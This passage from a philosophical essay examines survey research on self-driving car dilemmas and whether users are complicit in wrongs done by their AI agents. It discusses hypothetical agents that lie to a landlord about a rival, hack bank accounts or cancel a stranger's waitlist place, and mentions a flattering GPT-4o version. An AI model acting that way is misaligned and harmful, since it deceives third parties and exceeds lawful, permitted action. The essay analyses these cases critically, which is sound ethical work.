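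In their seventh study, in a Danish laboratory, 128 people took all three perspectives on 28 dilemmas that varied the number of victims, whether children were present and whether the pedestrian was crossing against a red light. This time "passengers" with time to think sacrificed the pedestrians in 58 per cent of cases, and "pedestrians" did so in 43 per cent. Switching roles may have made participants more aware of whose side they were on.

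Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, found the same kind of gap in four German experiments of 312 to 388 people each. They varied the number of people at risk on one side from one to ten. At every ratio, "passengers" were less willing than "pedestrians" to sacrifice whoever was in the car. But the numbers also affected both groups' answers. Most "passengers" thought the car should kill them to save a group of pedestrians, and most "pedestrians" thought it should kill them to save a group of passengers.

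People may claim to be nobler than they are, so Mayer and colleagues ran a fifth experiment with 1,380 participants. Each imagined being a pedestrian whom the car could save by killing five passengers. One group answered directly whether it should. The others saw a statement that it should, paired with an unrelated one such as "I was born in November or December", and reported only whether they agreed with exactly one of the two or with both or neither. This hides each person's view of the car but lets researchers estimate the group's. About 15.8 per cent of Germans have birthdays in those two months, so if 40 per cent of participants want the car to save them, about 57 per cent should answer "both or neither" (0.40 × 0.158 + 0.60 × 0.842), compared with about 84 per cent if none do.

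This method gave an estimate of 40.1 per cent, compared with 41.0 per cent from direct questions. So people who offered to die for five others do not seem to have been showing off. The experiment did not test whether "passengers" were equally sincere.

Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019), in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, found less self-protection. In virtual reality, 184 people watched as passengers, pedestrians or observers while a car with two occupants headed towards two pedestrians. Nearly everyone wanted the car to avoid the pedestrians when that meant hitting a parked van. When it meant driving off a cliff, opinion was about evenly split, and passengers were less willing than the others to choose the cliff. In a second study, 368 people watched short animations. Perspective affected their judgements of human drivers but made little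 difference to their judgements of self-driving cars.

The van and cliff cases suggest that people favour their own side mainly when they expect to die otherwise. This doesn't explain the second study, in which the car could spare the pedestrians only by swerving into a freight train. Part of the reason may be statistical. Kallioinen and colleagues allowed for the similarity between one person's answers, whereas Mayer and colleagues pooled all the answers as if they were independent, which makes small differences easier to detect. But the gap between Mayer's passengers and pedestrians is large enough to detect even if each person's repeated answers are counted as one. Kallioinen's second study had fewer than 50 people in each of its eight conditions and could have missed a moderate gap. Most likely, people do prefer their own side, but many give up that preference when several lives are at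 stake.

### The passenger in the driver's seat

Frank and colleagues also tested whether it matters where the passenger sits. In their fifth study, 302 people saw one passenger and one pedestrian, with the passenger either in the left front seat or in the back. The car drove itself and the picture showed no steering wheel. These are the shares who chose to kill the pedestrian:

| Participant's perspective | Passenger in front | Passenger in back |
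|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 16% | 30% |
| Passenger | 18% | 45% |
| Observer | 26% | 29% |

Overall, the odds of sacrificing the pedestrian were 2.23 times as high when the passenger sat in the back. Frank and colleagues conclude that people attribute control to whoever sits where a driver would, and are more willing to sacrifice that person. If so, participants were mistaken, since neither passenger could do anything about the crash.

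The explanation is plausible, but the study did not measure how much control participants thought the passenger had. Observers should have been just as easy to mislead, yet their answers hardly changed. Each percentage is based on only about 50 people, so that difference between the groups could be due to chance.

### The limits of forced choices

Most of these studies made participants decide who should die. In *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a 2021 survey of 406 people, respondents could also say that they had no preference, and did so in 18.9 per cent of cases. In 62.5 per cent of cases, they wanted the car to swerve and spare the pedestrians.

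In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) gave 102 people nine dilemmas in which the two possible victims differed in age, gender or social status. Participants could choose a victim or pick a third option that ignored the difference: staying on course, choosing at random or alternating. They chose the third option 68 per cent of the time overall. They chose it 90 per cent of the time when the victims differed in gender but only 41 per cent when they differed in age, because most preferred to save a child over an elderly person. Staying on course was the most popular impartial option.

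Paulo and colleagues define impartiality as leaving certain facts about people out of a decision, and point out that this alone does not tell the car what to do. They did not compare passengers with pedestrians. The dispute is over whether an impartial car should ignore that one of the two is its customer. If it should, staying on course would spare the pedestrian in the car case, because the obstacle is straight ahead, but it would kill a pedestrian standing where the obstacle fell.

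Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025), in *All things equal*, interviewed 46 experts who design, deploy or regulate driverless cars. In one of their two scenarios, which was almost the car case, a boulder falls and the car must either hit it and kill the occupant or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. Few experts defended favouring the occupant. One argued that the car should stay on the road even if that killed several passengers, because the pedestrian "has nothing to do with it". Six avoided the question, one of them by insisting that the car might brake in time.

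The evasive experts had a point, because real driving involves risks rather than certain outcomes. Bonnefon and colleagues admit that their scenarios left out all uncertainty about the outcome. But the conflict between protecting passengers and protecting others still exists. If a car always keeps a little further from lorries and a little closer to cyclists, this hardly matters on any one trip, but over millions of trips it will save some passengers and kill some cyclists. A user who wants a car that favours them wants a policy of this kind, and will probably never face the dramatic choice in the surveys.

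### Whether users may put themselves first

The surveys cannot settle whether such a policy is permissible. Almost everyone thinks that people may give their own lives more weight than a stranger's. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that morality permits people to give their own concerns extra weight. If a woman could save two strangers by dying for them, doing so would be admirable, but declining would not be wrong. Parents may favour their children even more strongly, and many people would think it strange for a father to buy a car programmed to give his daughter's life no priority over a passer-by's.

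But being allowed to refuse a sacrifice is different from being allowed to impose one on someone else. Fiona Woollard, in *Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), argues that the rule against doing harm protects people from having harm imposed on them, and that without this protection even our own bodies would not really belong to us. On this view, the passenger may not treat the pedestrian's body as something to use up for her own safety.

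In the car case, the car that swerves harms the pedestrian, who was in no danger from the obstacle. If the pedestrian had been straight ahead, with a wall beside the road, a self-favouring car would have kept going. It would still have harmed the pedestrian by running them over, though this may look more like allowing harm because the car didn't turn. Philippa Foot, who introduced the trolley problem in 1967, similarly thought that a tram driver kills people on either track.

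This doesn't show that the passenger does wrong by getting in. She doesn't steer, and unless she chose how the car responds to emergencies, the rule against doing harm applies more directly to the people who did. Whether she shares in their wrong by using the car is a question about complicity. The rule also can't forbid every small risk to other people, or nobody could drive. The problem is then how to share the risks of traffic fairly.

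In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* (2021), Antti Kauppinen argues that those who create a risk should bear more of it. In his view, people who voluntarily do something that foreseeably endangers others, despite having reasonable alternatives, become to some degree liable to harm. This means they lose part of their claim against being harmed, which is different from owing compensation. He argues that merely choosing to use a driverless car typically has this effect, so such cars should shift risk from bystanders to users, other things being equal. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving reached a similar conclusion in 2017. According to Kallioinen and colleagues, its guidelines forbid people who generate traffic risks from sacrificing those who are not involved.

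Kauppinen's argument gives the taxi passenger a reason to accept more risk than the pedestrian, but the strength of that reason depends on the passenger's alternatives. If she could have taken the bus, the argument applies fully. If she is disabled and the taxi is her only way to reach a hospital, it hardly applies, and it doesn't apply at all to a baby on her lap. A car can't easily detect these differences. Kauppinen accepts this and counts it as a reason against introducing the cars or for restricting their use.

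The safety of driverless cars helps to justify taking a driverless taxi, but it is a poor defence of choosing one that favours its passenger if an impartial taxi was just as easy to order. The extra risk to pedestrians then has no benefit except the passenger's own protection, and she could have avoided imposing it without giving up the ride.

### When everyone's car does the same

The philosophers Francis and Karhu make a point that appeals to users' own interests: everyone may be safer if nobody may favour the occupants of their car. A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Eve and Finn each own a driverless car, and each spends some time walking near the other's. An impartial car exposes its owner to 3 units of risk and the other person to 1. A self-favouring car cuts its owner's risk to 1 but raises the other person's to 5. Each person's total is the risk from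 riding in their own car plus the risk from walking near the other's:

| | Finn's car is impartial | Finn's car favours Finn |
|---|---|---|
| Eve's car is impartial | Eve 4, Finn 4 | Eve 8, Finn 2 |
| Eve's car favours Eve | Eve 2, Finn 8 | Eve 6, Finn 6 |

Whatever Finn does, Eve lowers her own risk by 2 if her car favours her. The same is true of Finn. But if both cars favour their users, Eve and Finn each have a risk of 6, rather than the 4 they would each have if neither car did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a rule that stopped both cars from favouring their users would make both people safer.

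The result depends on the numbers. Favouring the owner here lowers the owner's risk by 2 units and raises the other person's by 4. If it raised the other person's by only 2, the rule would not change either person's risk. The result also depends on how much each person walks. If Eve walked only a third as much, her risk would be about 2.7 when both cars are self-favouring and 3.3 when both are impartial, so the rule would make her less safe. In this example she gains from the rule only if she walks at least half as much as before. People who seldom leave their cars might therefore reject the rule, and Francis and Karhu's argument gives them no selfish reason to change their minds. The argument from doing harm and Kauppinen's argument still apply to them.

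### Ethics settings

Makers could let each user choose a policy instead of choosing one for everyone. Jason Millar defends this in *Technology as Moral Proxy* (2015), using a case in which a child falls in front of a car at the mouth of a narrow tunnel. The car must hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Millar compares an engineer who settles this in advance to a doctor who overrides a patient's wishes about treatment.

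Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor describe a dial in *The Ethical Knob* (2017) that lets the user of a self-driving car set how much weight it gives her life compared with other people's. The settings range from altruistic through impartial to egoistic. The car combines this weight with its estimate of each person's risk of death. Suppose that hitting an obstacle has a 0.3 chance of killing the user, and swerving has a 0.6 chance of killing a pedestrian. On the impartial setting, the car stays on course. If the user has set her life to count three times as much as the pedestrian's, the car compares 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 with 0.6, and swerves.

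Millar's comparison with patients supports only the altruistic half of the dial. Patients may refuse treatment because the body at stake is their own, which is a good reason to let a user give up some of her own protection but not a pedestrian's. Even the altruistic half raises a difficulty when she has a passenger, who may not have agreed to the extra risk.

Nyholm is clearly right that settings may make owners easier to hold responsible. If the taxi had a dial, the passenger could have prevented the injury by choosing another setting, without giving up the ride. She would also have known what kind of harm an egoistic setting might cause, so she would come much closer to meeting both the control and the knowledge conditions. A driver who swerves into someone in half a second of terror can plead panic, but she can't, because she chose the same response calmly and in advance. She is more like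 the man who tells his agent to get the flat "whatever it takes" and means it.

A user who never touches the dial has still made a choice if the car explained its egoistic default when she bought it and she confirmed it. But the maker has chosen for her if the setting is deep in a menu. Bonnefon and colleagues ask whether a buyer who knowingly chooses one of several algorithms is to blame for the harm it does. Such a buyer deserves at least some blame for a choice that put others at unreasonable risk.

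Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting* (2017), argue that personal settings would produce a prisoner's dilemma like Eve and Finn's. They want the law to require one setting that minimises harm overall. Users would then be roughly where they were without a dial, because they could no longer choose how the car shares out the danger.

The main practical objection to a law requiring impartial cars is Bonnefon's worry that fewer people would adopt them. Suppose a car with a human driver imposes 10 units of risk in total, a self-favouring driverless car imposes 6, and an impartial one imposes 4. Each switch from a human driver then saves 4 units with a self-favouring car and 6 with an impartial one, so the law reduces harm only if more than two-thirds as many people still switch. Bonnefon's medians of 59 and 21 suggest a bigger drop than that,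 but ratings of an unfamiliar product predict sales poorly. If the law did fail this test, the government would have a reason to tolerate self-favouring cars, but it would be no fairer for a particular buyer to want one.

### Loyalty in AI agents

People also want AI agents to be loyal, which can mean two things. In *AI Loyalty* (2020), Anthony Aguirre and colleagues want AI systems to serve their users instead of the companies that build them, much as lawyers must put clients before their own profit. An agent that recommends a hotel because the hotel paid its developer is disloyal in this sense. This kind of loyalty takes nothing from third parties that they were entitled to. The other kind is favouring the user at other people's expense, and an agent can have either kind without the other.

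An agent is meant to favour its user to some extent. The man in the rental case may fairly expect his agent to reply to the landlord within seconds, present his payslips well and say nothing about his rival's excellent references. If this works, the rival loses the flat, but he was never entitled to it, and only one applicant could have it. Pedestrians, however, are entitled not to be run over, and they haven't entered a competition with a car's passenger. Harming them for the passenger's sake therefore needs a justification that outcompeting another applicant does not.

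The agent loses this advantage when it lies. American lawyers must argue for their clients, but their profession's model rules forbid them to knowingly make false statements of material fact to outsiders. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic similarly tells its model Claude to be "honest and considerate toward the other party in a negotiation" without representing that party's interests, and not to harm or deceive third parties on behalf of those it works for. These instructions would permit everything the man could fairly want but rule out the message about unpaid rent. The constitution describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and a user can't infer from it that Claude always will.

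Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), warn about "AI henchmen", loyal agents willing to break the law for their users. They argue that developers should design agents to obey the law even when a user orders otherwise. Such a design would have stopped the system in the money case, since hacking bank accounts is plainly a crime. It would help less in the gym case. Cancelling a stranger's place on a waitlist may be legal, but it is unfair because it takes away something the stranger already had.

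The excuse of self-preservation that applies to cars does not apply in the rental case, because the man was never in danger. Agents also seldom face a forced choice. A car has half a second and two bad options, but an agent can usually stop and ask, or compete honestly and lose, so its user can rarely say that somebody had to suffer. The survey results may not apply to agents either. People who would die for five strangers in a thought experiment might still want an agent that slightly distorts the truth for them, since far less is at stake and they may never learn who lost.

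Francis and Karhu's point applies fairly well here too. Suppose two equally good applicants want the same flat, so each has an even chance of getting it. If one applicant's AI agent smears the other, its user's chance goes up. If both agents do it, the chances are even again, but the landlord now thinks badly of both applicants. On the road, favouring oneself is collectively harmful only if it harms others more than it protects oneself. Here the number of flats is fixed, so one applicant's gain from lying is the other's loss, and the damage to reputations leaves them worse off overall.

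But while nearly every car passenger is sometimes a pedestrian, someone with an expensive agent may keep competing against people who have a cheap one or none. Such a user has little selfish reason to want a rule against unfair tactics, and has to be fair without that incentive.

Agents already have something like an ethics dial, because users can say in ordinary words how hard an agent should push. The instruction "Don't stand down" in MJ Rathbun's file was one setting, and Graham Barlow's standing instruction to use only an ordinary user's options is another. A user who asks for a tough negotiator has done nothing wrong, provided that tough means holding out for a lower rent. A user who picks an agent because it is known for getting rivals out of the way is in effect choosing the egoistic setting.

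## Complicity in what the machine does

A user who picks an agent because it sidelines rivals leaves the harmful work to the agent. If the agent were a person, most people would call the user an accomplice, but it is less clear whether anyone can be an accomplice to a program. The question matters for users who did nothing obviously wrong themselves but caused a wrong through an agent.

### Accomplices and bystanders

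Suppose Gil burgles a house. Hana climbs in with him. Ivo lent them a ladder, knowing what it was for. Jo hears the glass break next door and ignores it. Gil gives his nephew a stolen watch for his birthday.

Complicity means sharing in another's wrong by contributing to it or joining in its purpose, and Ivo is the standard example. Hana does something worse, because she commits the burglary herself. Chiara Lepora, of Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin would call her a co-principal. They hold in *On complicity and compromise* (2017) that each co-principal bears full responsibility for the joint wrong.

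Jo only failed to prevent it. The legal philosopher John Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, thinks this can be enough for complicity, since preventing wrongs is everyone's concern. But people are usually better placed to prevent their own wrongs than other people's, so he accepts that failing to step in often doesn't make someone an accomplice. The nephew contributed nothing and only benefits. Gardner discusses the similar case of companies that profit from roads and railways built by slave labour. They may be compounding a wrong, but they did not help bring it about.

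All three users benefited from what the AI did, as would a flatmate who moved into the flat, but benefiting alone does not make any of them complicit.

### Joining in and making a difference

Philosophers disagree about what Ivo must have done to count as an accomplice. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it. His example is the 1945 bombing of Dresden, which involved so many aircraft that most airmen could truthfully say the city would have burned without them. Kutz holds them accountable anyway, "independently of the actual difference" each one made. As Peter Levine puts it in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, there would be something morally wrong with an airman who didn't care what happened because his own plane had changed nothing.

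Gardner thinks Kutz gives up on causation too quickly. For Gardner, accomplices make a difference to the world through the person who commits the wrong. If Ivo's ladder stays in the van, he has tried to help and failed, which may be wrong but isn't complicity. If Gil uses the ladder, Ivo is an accomplice even if Gil could have found another. Gardner discusses the arms dealer who says somebody else would have sold the weapons. This could justify the sale only if the dealer sold them to keep the other person from doing so, which isn't why arms dealers sell weapons.

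Lepora and Goodin also require a contribution, but not a shared purpose. Their book, *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), sets three minimum conditions: the contribution is neither involuntary nor accidental, the person knows or should know that they are contributing, and the person knows or should know that what they are contributing to is wrong. They accuse Kutz of confusing contributing with participating. Someone who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop.

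A case in the philosopher Saba Bazargan-Forward's *Complicity* (2017) supports them. A woman with a grudge against a bank sees it being robbed and delays a passing patrol car by pretending to need help. The robbers never find out about her, so she is hardly acting together with them, yet she is legally an accessory.

Whether a user counts as complicit can depend largely on the account used. The man in the rental case contributed to the email about his rival, since there would have been no email without his instruction. But he did not join in any plan to lie, so Kutz's principle gives no reason to call him complicit. On Lepora and Goodin's account, his complicity depends on whether he should have known.

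### Lepora and Goodin's formula

Lepora and Goodin also offer a way to measure complicity. In their book, blameworthiness for an act of complicity is a function of how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the accomplice is for contributing, how much the act contributes, and how far the accomplice shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Joseph Reagle's summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives this as an equation:

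CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

CB is the blame for complicity, RF the responsibility factor, BF the badness factor, CF the contribution factor and SP shared purpose. RF depends on whether the act was voluntary and on what the person knew or should have known. If any of these conditions fails completely, RF is zero and so is CB. This is why a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is complicit but not to blame. CF covers how essential the act was, how close it was to the harm, whether it could be reversed and whether the person helped plan the wrong.

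Here is the formula applied to three versions of the man in the rental case, using invented values between 0 and 1. The badness of a lie that costs someone a flat is 0.4. His contribution is 0.8 in all three versions, because he was essential but did not plan the lie.

| The man's instruction | RF | SP | Calculation | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Get the flat honestly", with no reason to expect a lie | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
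| "Get the flat", when he should have thought of lying | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 | 0.16 |
| "Get the flat whatever it takes", hoping for a lie | 0.9 | 0.6 | (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8) + (0.9 × 0.6) | 0.83 |

The order is plausible, but the numbers should not be taken too seriously. Nearly two-thirds of the third man's total comes from shared purpose, which the equation does not multiply by the badness of the wrong. If the lie had been trivial, with a badness of 0.01, he would still score 0.55. Someone as careless as the second man, but whose carelessness helped a murderer (badness 1), would score only 0.40. The formula avoids this only if the value for shared purpose already reflects how bad the purpose is. It is probably more useful as a list of questions than as a calculation.

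The blame it measures is also only "pro tanto", meaning blame for complicity before considering any justification. Lepora and Goodin developed the theory partly for aid workers, who may have to supply a warlord to feed the hungry. They would say that such workers contribute to a wrong but may still be right to do it. The man with the email agent has no comparable justification.

A deeper problem is that the third row depends on two assumptions: that the agent had a purpose the man could share, and that its email was a wrong he could contribute to.

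### The missing wrongdoer

The difficulty can be put as an argument:

- A person can be complicit only in a wrong that someone else commits.
- Only a moral agent can commit a wrong.
- An AI is not a moral agent.
- Therefore nobody can be complicit in what an AI does.

Gardner accepts the first premise, as do Lepora and Goodin. Most philosophers accept the third for today's machines, and Radanliev (2026) defends it in *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*. He holds that people can give an AI system authority to act, but responsibility stays with those who design it and delegate to it.

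The conclusion would not clear the user of blame. Someone who lets a vicious dog loose in a playground isn't the dog's accomplice, but that doesn't make him any less blameworthy. The argument casts doubt only on the idea that a user can take on blame from the machine's conduct, as Ivo takes on blame from Gil's.

One reply is that the main wrongdoer need not be to blame. Lepora and Goodin imagine that Sam forces Jim to kill a woman by threatening to kill Jim's wife. Jim has done the worse thing, but under duress, so Sam is more to blame. They conclude that an accomplice's blame depends on how bad the wrong is, not on how blameworthy the wrongdoer is. But Jim had a duty not to kill and broke it, even if he has an excuse. A program that has no duties has broken none, and what it does is no more a wrong than a rockfall is. The argument therefore still holds in a slightly narrower form, and this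 reply isn't enough to avoid its conclusion.

### The user as direct author

In 1840 an English court convicted Catherine Michael of murdering her baby. Intending to kill the baby, she had given its nurse a bottle of laudanum and said it was medicine. The nurse decided that the baby didn't need any and left the bottle on the mantelpiece, where a five-year-old boy found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. Michael could not have been an accomplice, because neither the nurse nor the boy was a murderer. Lawyers call such go-betweens innocent agents and treat the person who uses them as having committed the crime.

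An AI could be an innocent agent too. Bazargan-Forward compares someone who asks a friend to kill an enemy, knowing the friend is 60 per cent likely to do it, with someone who builds a machine to kill the enemy that works 60 per cent of the time. He argues that if the enemy dies, the basis of that person's liability is the same in both cases, because either way they culpably caused the death.

Gardner would disagree about the friend. In his view, a hitman is the killer and whoever pays him is an accomplice. But Gardner defines killing as causing death other than by contributing to a killing by someone else, and a machine is not someone else. His account and Bazargan-Forward's therefore have the same implication for AI. When Henry Brown orders the system to break into the bank, he robs the bank himself, and his position is worse because there is no other wrongdoer.

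The original money case is harder, because Michael wanted the baby to die and Brown only wanted money. People who intend a result are not excused because it came about in an unexpected way, but they might be excused if the result itself was unexpected. Gardner adds that a person causes a death only if no abnormal act or event comes between that person's act and the death. If it is a freak event for an AI system to rob a bank, Brown merely gave the occasion for the robbery. If such systems are known to do this sort of thing, he caused the losses, much as a careless driver causes a crash. Direct authorship therefore does not settle the questions about control and foresight.

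Whether the AI itself can be a wrongdoer affects how to judge a user who watches and does nothing. Gardner compares two parents. One goes away for a month and leaves a toddler locked in without food, and the other fails to stop somebody else from poisoning the child. The first has killed the child, while the second is at most an accomplice. A user who sees his AI agent drafting a lie and lets it go out is closer to the first parent, because there is no other wrongdoer for him to be an accomplice to.

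The rental case is complicated by deceit, which Gardner counts among the acts that a person cannot commit through another wrongdoer. If I pay you to lie, you are the liar and I am your accomplice. The man in the rental case asserted nothing about his rival, and a program that can't commit wrongs presumably can't lie in the full sense either, so perhaps nobody lied. Bazargan-Forward thinks such points are about words, and that paying for a lie is morally equivalent to telling one. That seems right if the man wanted a lie. If he didn't, it is more accurate to say that he carelessly allowed the landlord to be misled. The rival lost the flat because of a falsehood in either case.

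### Complicity with the developer

The taxi passenger only named a destination, so it would be strange to call her the author of the swerve. But people at the manufacturer decided that the car should mount the pavement to protect its passenger. If that decision was wrong, there is a human wrong in which she could be complicit, and the missing-wrongdoer argument doesn't apply.

The company made the decision before she ordered the taxi, so she can't have contributed to it. She could only help keep the policy in force, by paying for a service that runs on it. To be complicit, she must also have known about the policy or been at fault for not knowing. Lepora and Goodin count ignorance as a fault only when the person could and should have found out. If the company kept its policy secret, she could not have known and is not to blame. If it advertised that its cars put passengers first, and she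 chose it for that reason, she also shares the company's purpose.

Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024), in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, discuss a fertility clinic whose board encourages doctors to routinely sell unproven extras. A doctor who offers them is complicit even if she doesn't share the board's interest in profit, because she knows about the policy and the clinic can't sell most of the extras without a doctor. If she refuses to offer them but says nothing about colleagues who do, Stanbury and colleagues call it acquiescence, which is a different failing. The passenger knows much less than this doctor, and the company needs the passenger much less than the clinic needs the doctor.

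This route is less useful for the other two cases, because no developer decided that the agent should smear rival applicants or that Brown's system should rob banks. A developer might have been reckless in releasing a system without testing it, and a user who knew that and subscribed anyway would share in the recklessness, but neither man knew of any such recklessness.

### Whether an AI is agent enough

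Another way to escape the argument is to deny that only full moral agents can commit wrongs. The philosopher Luciano Floridi describes AI as agency without intelligence, meaning that it acts on the world, responds to it and adjusts its behaviour, but understands nothing. According to Giessler's *AI Agents & Autonomous Action* (2026), Floridi adds a third category to persons and tools, for things that act autonomously but cannot be held responsible. In 2004, Floridi and Jeff Sanders had already argued that a program can be a moral agent in a limited sense, because it can do good or evil without having a mind.

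If they are right, the agent's email was a wrong that nobody was to blame for, and the man could be complicit in it. People could then still say, as they ordinarily do, that an agent cheated and its user went along with it. This view would fit the rental and money cases best, since those systems chose their own means over many steps, whereas the car responded to an obstacle in half a second as its makers had arranged.

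But a thin sense of agency may include too much. A guard dog also acts on the world and adjusts its behaviour, yet when it bites someone we ask why its owner left the gate open, not whether he was complicit. It also isn't obvious what the user's victims would gain, since calling him an accomplice to a mindless wrongdoer makes him no more to blame than calling him careless with a powerful tool.

The philosopher Olle Blomberg argues, against Gardner, that a person can be fully blameworthy for what someone else freely does, in much the same way as for their own acts. He rejects the assumption that an accomplice is always less guilty than the person who does the deed. That assumption could make a user look less to blame if he is treated as the AI's accomplice. But if Blomberg is right about free human beings, a user is hardly less to blame because a program came between him and the harm.

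### Acting in someone's name

The email about the rival served the man's interests, but it also came from his account, and the landlord read it as a message from him or on his behalf. Perhaps he is answerable for what the agent wrote because it wrote in his name, regardless of what he caused or intended.

Bazargan-Forward gives the example of a disabled man who asks a friend to clean his front yard. She agrees. Later she drives past a messy yard, doesn't realise it is his, and cleans it because she can't stand the sight of it, recklessly damaging a neighbour's prized orchids. The request had no influence on her at that moment, yet Bazargan-Forward thinks the man must help put the damage right, because she had agreed to act for him and the damage was a foreseeable result of the job.

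In his view, the strength of such a relationship depends on how the two parties see it, how formal the agreement is and how much is at stake. A stronger relationship makes the person liable for more kinds of act, and to a greater degree. Asking for a tidy yard creates a weak relationship, so the man would bear little or no liability if the friend had killed the neighbour's child.

This fits AI agents badly in one respect. The friend had to accept the request, and the man could have complained to her if she had let him down. An AI agent may output "I'll take care of it", but that isn't a promise if the agent can't owe anybody anything. The man's agreement is with the company that sells the software, and the company never agreed to write to his landlord.

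Blomberg (2024), in *Authority-Based Accountability is Causally Extended Accountability*, discusses a later version of the theory, in which one person settles the purpose of an act and another carries it out. The first person can be accountable for the purpose being wrongful. Blomberg's own view is that this is accountability for what one causes through someone else. For users, the later version would matter mainly when the purpose is bad from the start, as it is when Brown orders the break-in but not when the instruction is "Get the flat."

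Kirk Ludwig's work on proxy agency offers a better model for the emails. In *Proxy Agency in Collective Action* (2014), he asks how a spokesperson's announcement can count as the announcement of a whole company when most of its members say nothing. He answers that people have given the spokesperson a role in which the spokesperson's words count as the company's. The arrangement depends on the people concerned accepting it, and the proxy doesn't obviously need to understand it. For example, an automatic signing machine can sign a letter for a president because people treat the result as the president's signature.

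The man gave his agent such a role when he let it write from his account, and the landlord accepted that role by replying. So the message counts as the man's, meaning he has to stand behind it or correct it. Nothing like this happens in the other two cases, since pedestrians do not take a taxi's swerve as a statement from its passenger, and the bank never dealt with Brown's system as his representative.

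A role also has limits. A spokesperson who insults a journalist at a party has not done so on the company's behalf. The man could say that he authorised letters about his income, not about his rival's debts, but the landlord had no way to know that and may treat the message as the man's until he withdraws it. This makes the man answerable for the message, but not necessarily to blame for it. The law of agency similarly distinguishes between what someone authorised and what outsiders could reasonably believe they had authorised.

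### One rider among millions

If the taxi passenger is complicit with the company, her share seems extremely small. She may contribute nothing to how the cars behave.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company sells ten million rides a year and that its policy of favouring passengers kills five more pedestrians a year than an impartial policy would. The company would switch to an impartial policy if it lost enough rides, but nobody knows how many would be enough. If any number up to ten million is equally likely, each refused ride has a one in ten million chance of triggering the switch. The switch would save five lives a year, so each refusal makes a small but nonzero contribution, on average one life saved per two million refusals.

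The philosopher Shelly Kagan has defended this kind of reasoning about buying factory-farmed chicken. Mark Budolfson objects that one purchase is often far less likely to change what a business does than one would infer from the average, because businesses have waste and slack that absorb small changes in demand. A taxi company that has lost three hundred rides over its crash policy is still far from changing it, so one more refusal won't make a difference.

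Accounts that don't depend on making a difference might still hold the passenger responsible. Bazargan-Forward imagines a villain who collects hundreds of small donations to hire an assassin. She raises far more than she needs, so no single donation makes a difference, but he holds every donor liable because the villain promised to use the money for a murder and the donors accepted the promise. Kutz would also hold the donors accountable, since they meant to take part. But taxi passengers pay to get across town. They haven't joined a common project of endangering pedestrians, just as people who buy bread haven't joined a campaign to influence wheat prices.

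Even a rider who knows about the policy and disapproves of it may not share the blame for the deaths. In *Being implicated* (2021), Gunnar Björnsson describes a crowd who pour a solvent into a lake after a reliable source has wrongly told them that it is harmless. Adam knows that it is toxic and pours in a little too. The fish die, as they would have without him. Björnsson thinks that we may fairly be indignant at Adam's recklessness but not blame him for the dead fish, because the others were innocent. If they had all known, each would be implicated in the fish's deaths. By this reasoning, a well-informed passenger among millions of ignorant ones is to blame at most for her own attitude and for the small risk of her ride. Her moral position would get worse as the policy became common knowledge.

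Some users have more influence than riders do. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its model GPT-4o that flattered people excessively, and traced the problem partly to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A person who rates an agent highly for succeeding ruthlessly may contribute a little to similar behavior in the future. An owner who campaigns for cars that put passengers first contributes more than any rider, and does share that purpose.

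### Keeping the gain

Suppose the man moves in and, a month later, finds the email in his sent folder. He is shocked, but he closes the laptop and stays in the flat. If he was blameless until then, he may now seem to be an accomplice to the lie.

That can't be quite right if complicity requires a contribution, because nothing he does now can contribute to an email sent last month. For this reason, Lepora and Goodin say that pardoning a wrong that is wholly past may fall short of complicity. But they count condoning as complicit when it encourages further wrongs. For example, a burglar who knows that his brother always forgives him may burgle more.

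A benefit is also not tainted simply because a wrong produced it. In a 1975 article on preferential hiring, Robert Fullinwider imagines that my neighbour pays a crew to repave his driveway, but his enemy switches the instructions and the crew paves mine while I am away. I have gained from a wrong, but I didn't ask for the driveway and can't return it, and it isn't obvious that I must pay for it. The taxi passenger is in the same position, since she gained her safety through harm to the pedestrian but cannot return it.

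Daniel Butt thinks beneficiaries bear more responsibility. In *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007), he argues that people who sincerely condemn a wrong should not be content to keep benefiting from it while its victims suffer. This explains why the man who closes the laptop is disturbing, since he may say the lie was terrible but is acting as if he were glad of it.

To ratify an act is to adopt it as one's own after the fact, knowing what it was. In law, this can bind a person as if they had authorised the act beforehand. But it can hardly make them morally to blame from the beginning. If Brown had died the day after the robbery without hearing of it, any blame he bore would have come from giving the instruction. It would be odd if living another week and deciding to keep the money changed how he had behaved on the day he gave the instruction. Keeping the money so easily may be evidence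 that he would have welcomed the robbery in advance, but it isn't proof, because people do rationalise windfalls they would never have asked for.

Brown does wrong, however, if he keeps the money from now on, because it belongs to the bank's clients and he is withholding it from them. That wrong is his own, and he can be guilty of it without being an accomplice to the robbery. The man in the rental case is in a similar position if he finds the email before the landlord has chosen, because his silence would let the falsehood affect the choice. Staying silent is also wrong if he finds it later and the landlord still believes that the rival doesn't pay rent, since the landlord may repeat it. If the landlord asks him whether the story is true and he says yes, he tells a lie, which no one in the case had done before.

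Once the rival has found another home and the landlord knows the truth, much less of the wrong remains for the man to continue. Staying may still be shabby of him, but it no longer keeps anyone out of a home.

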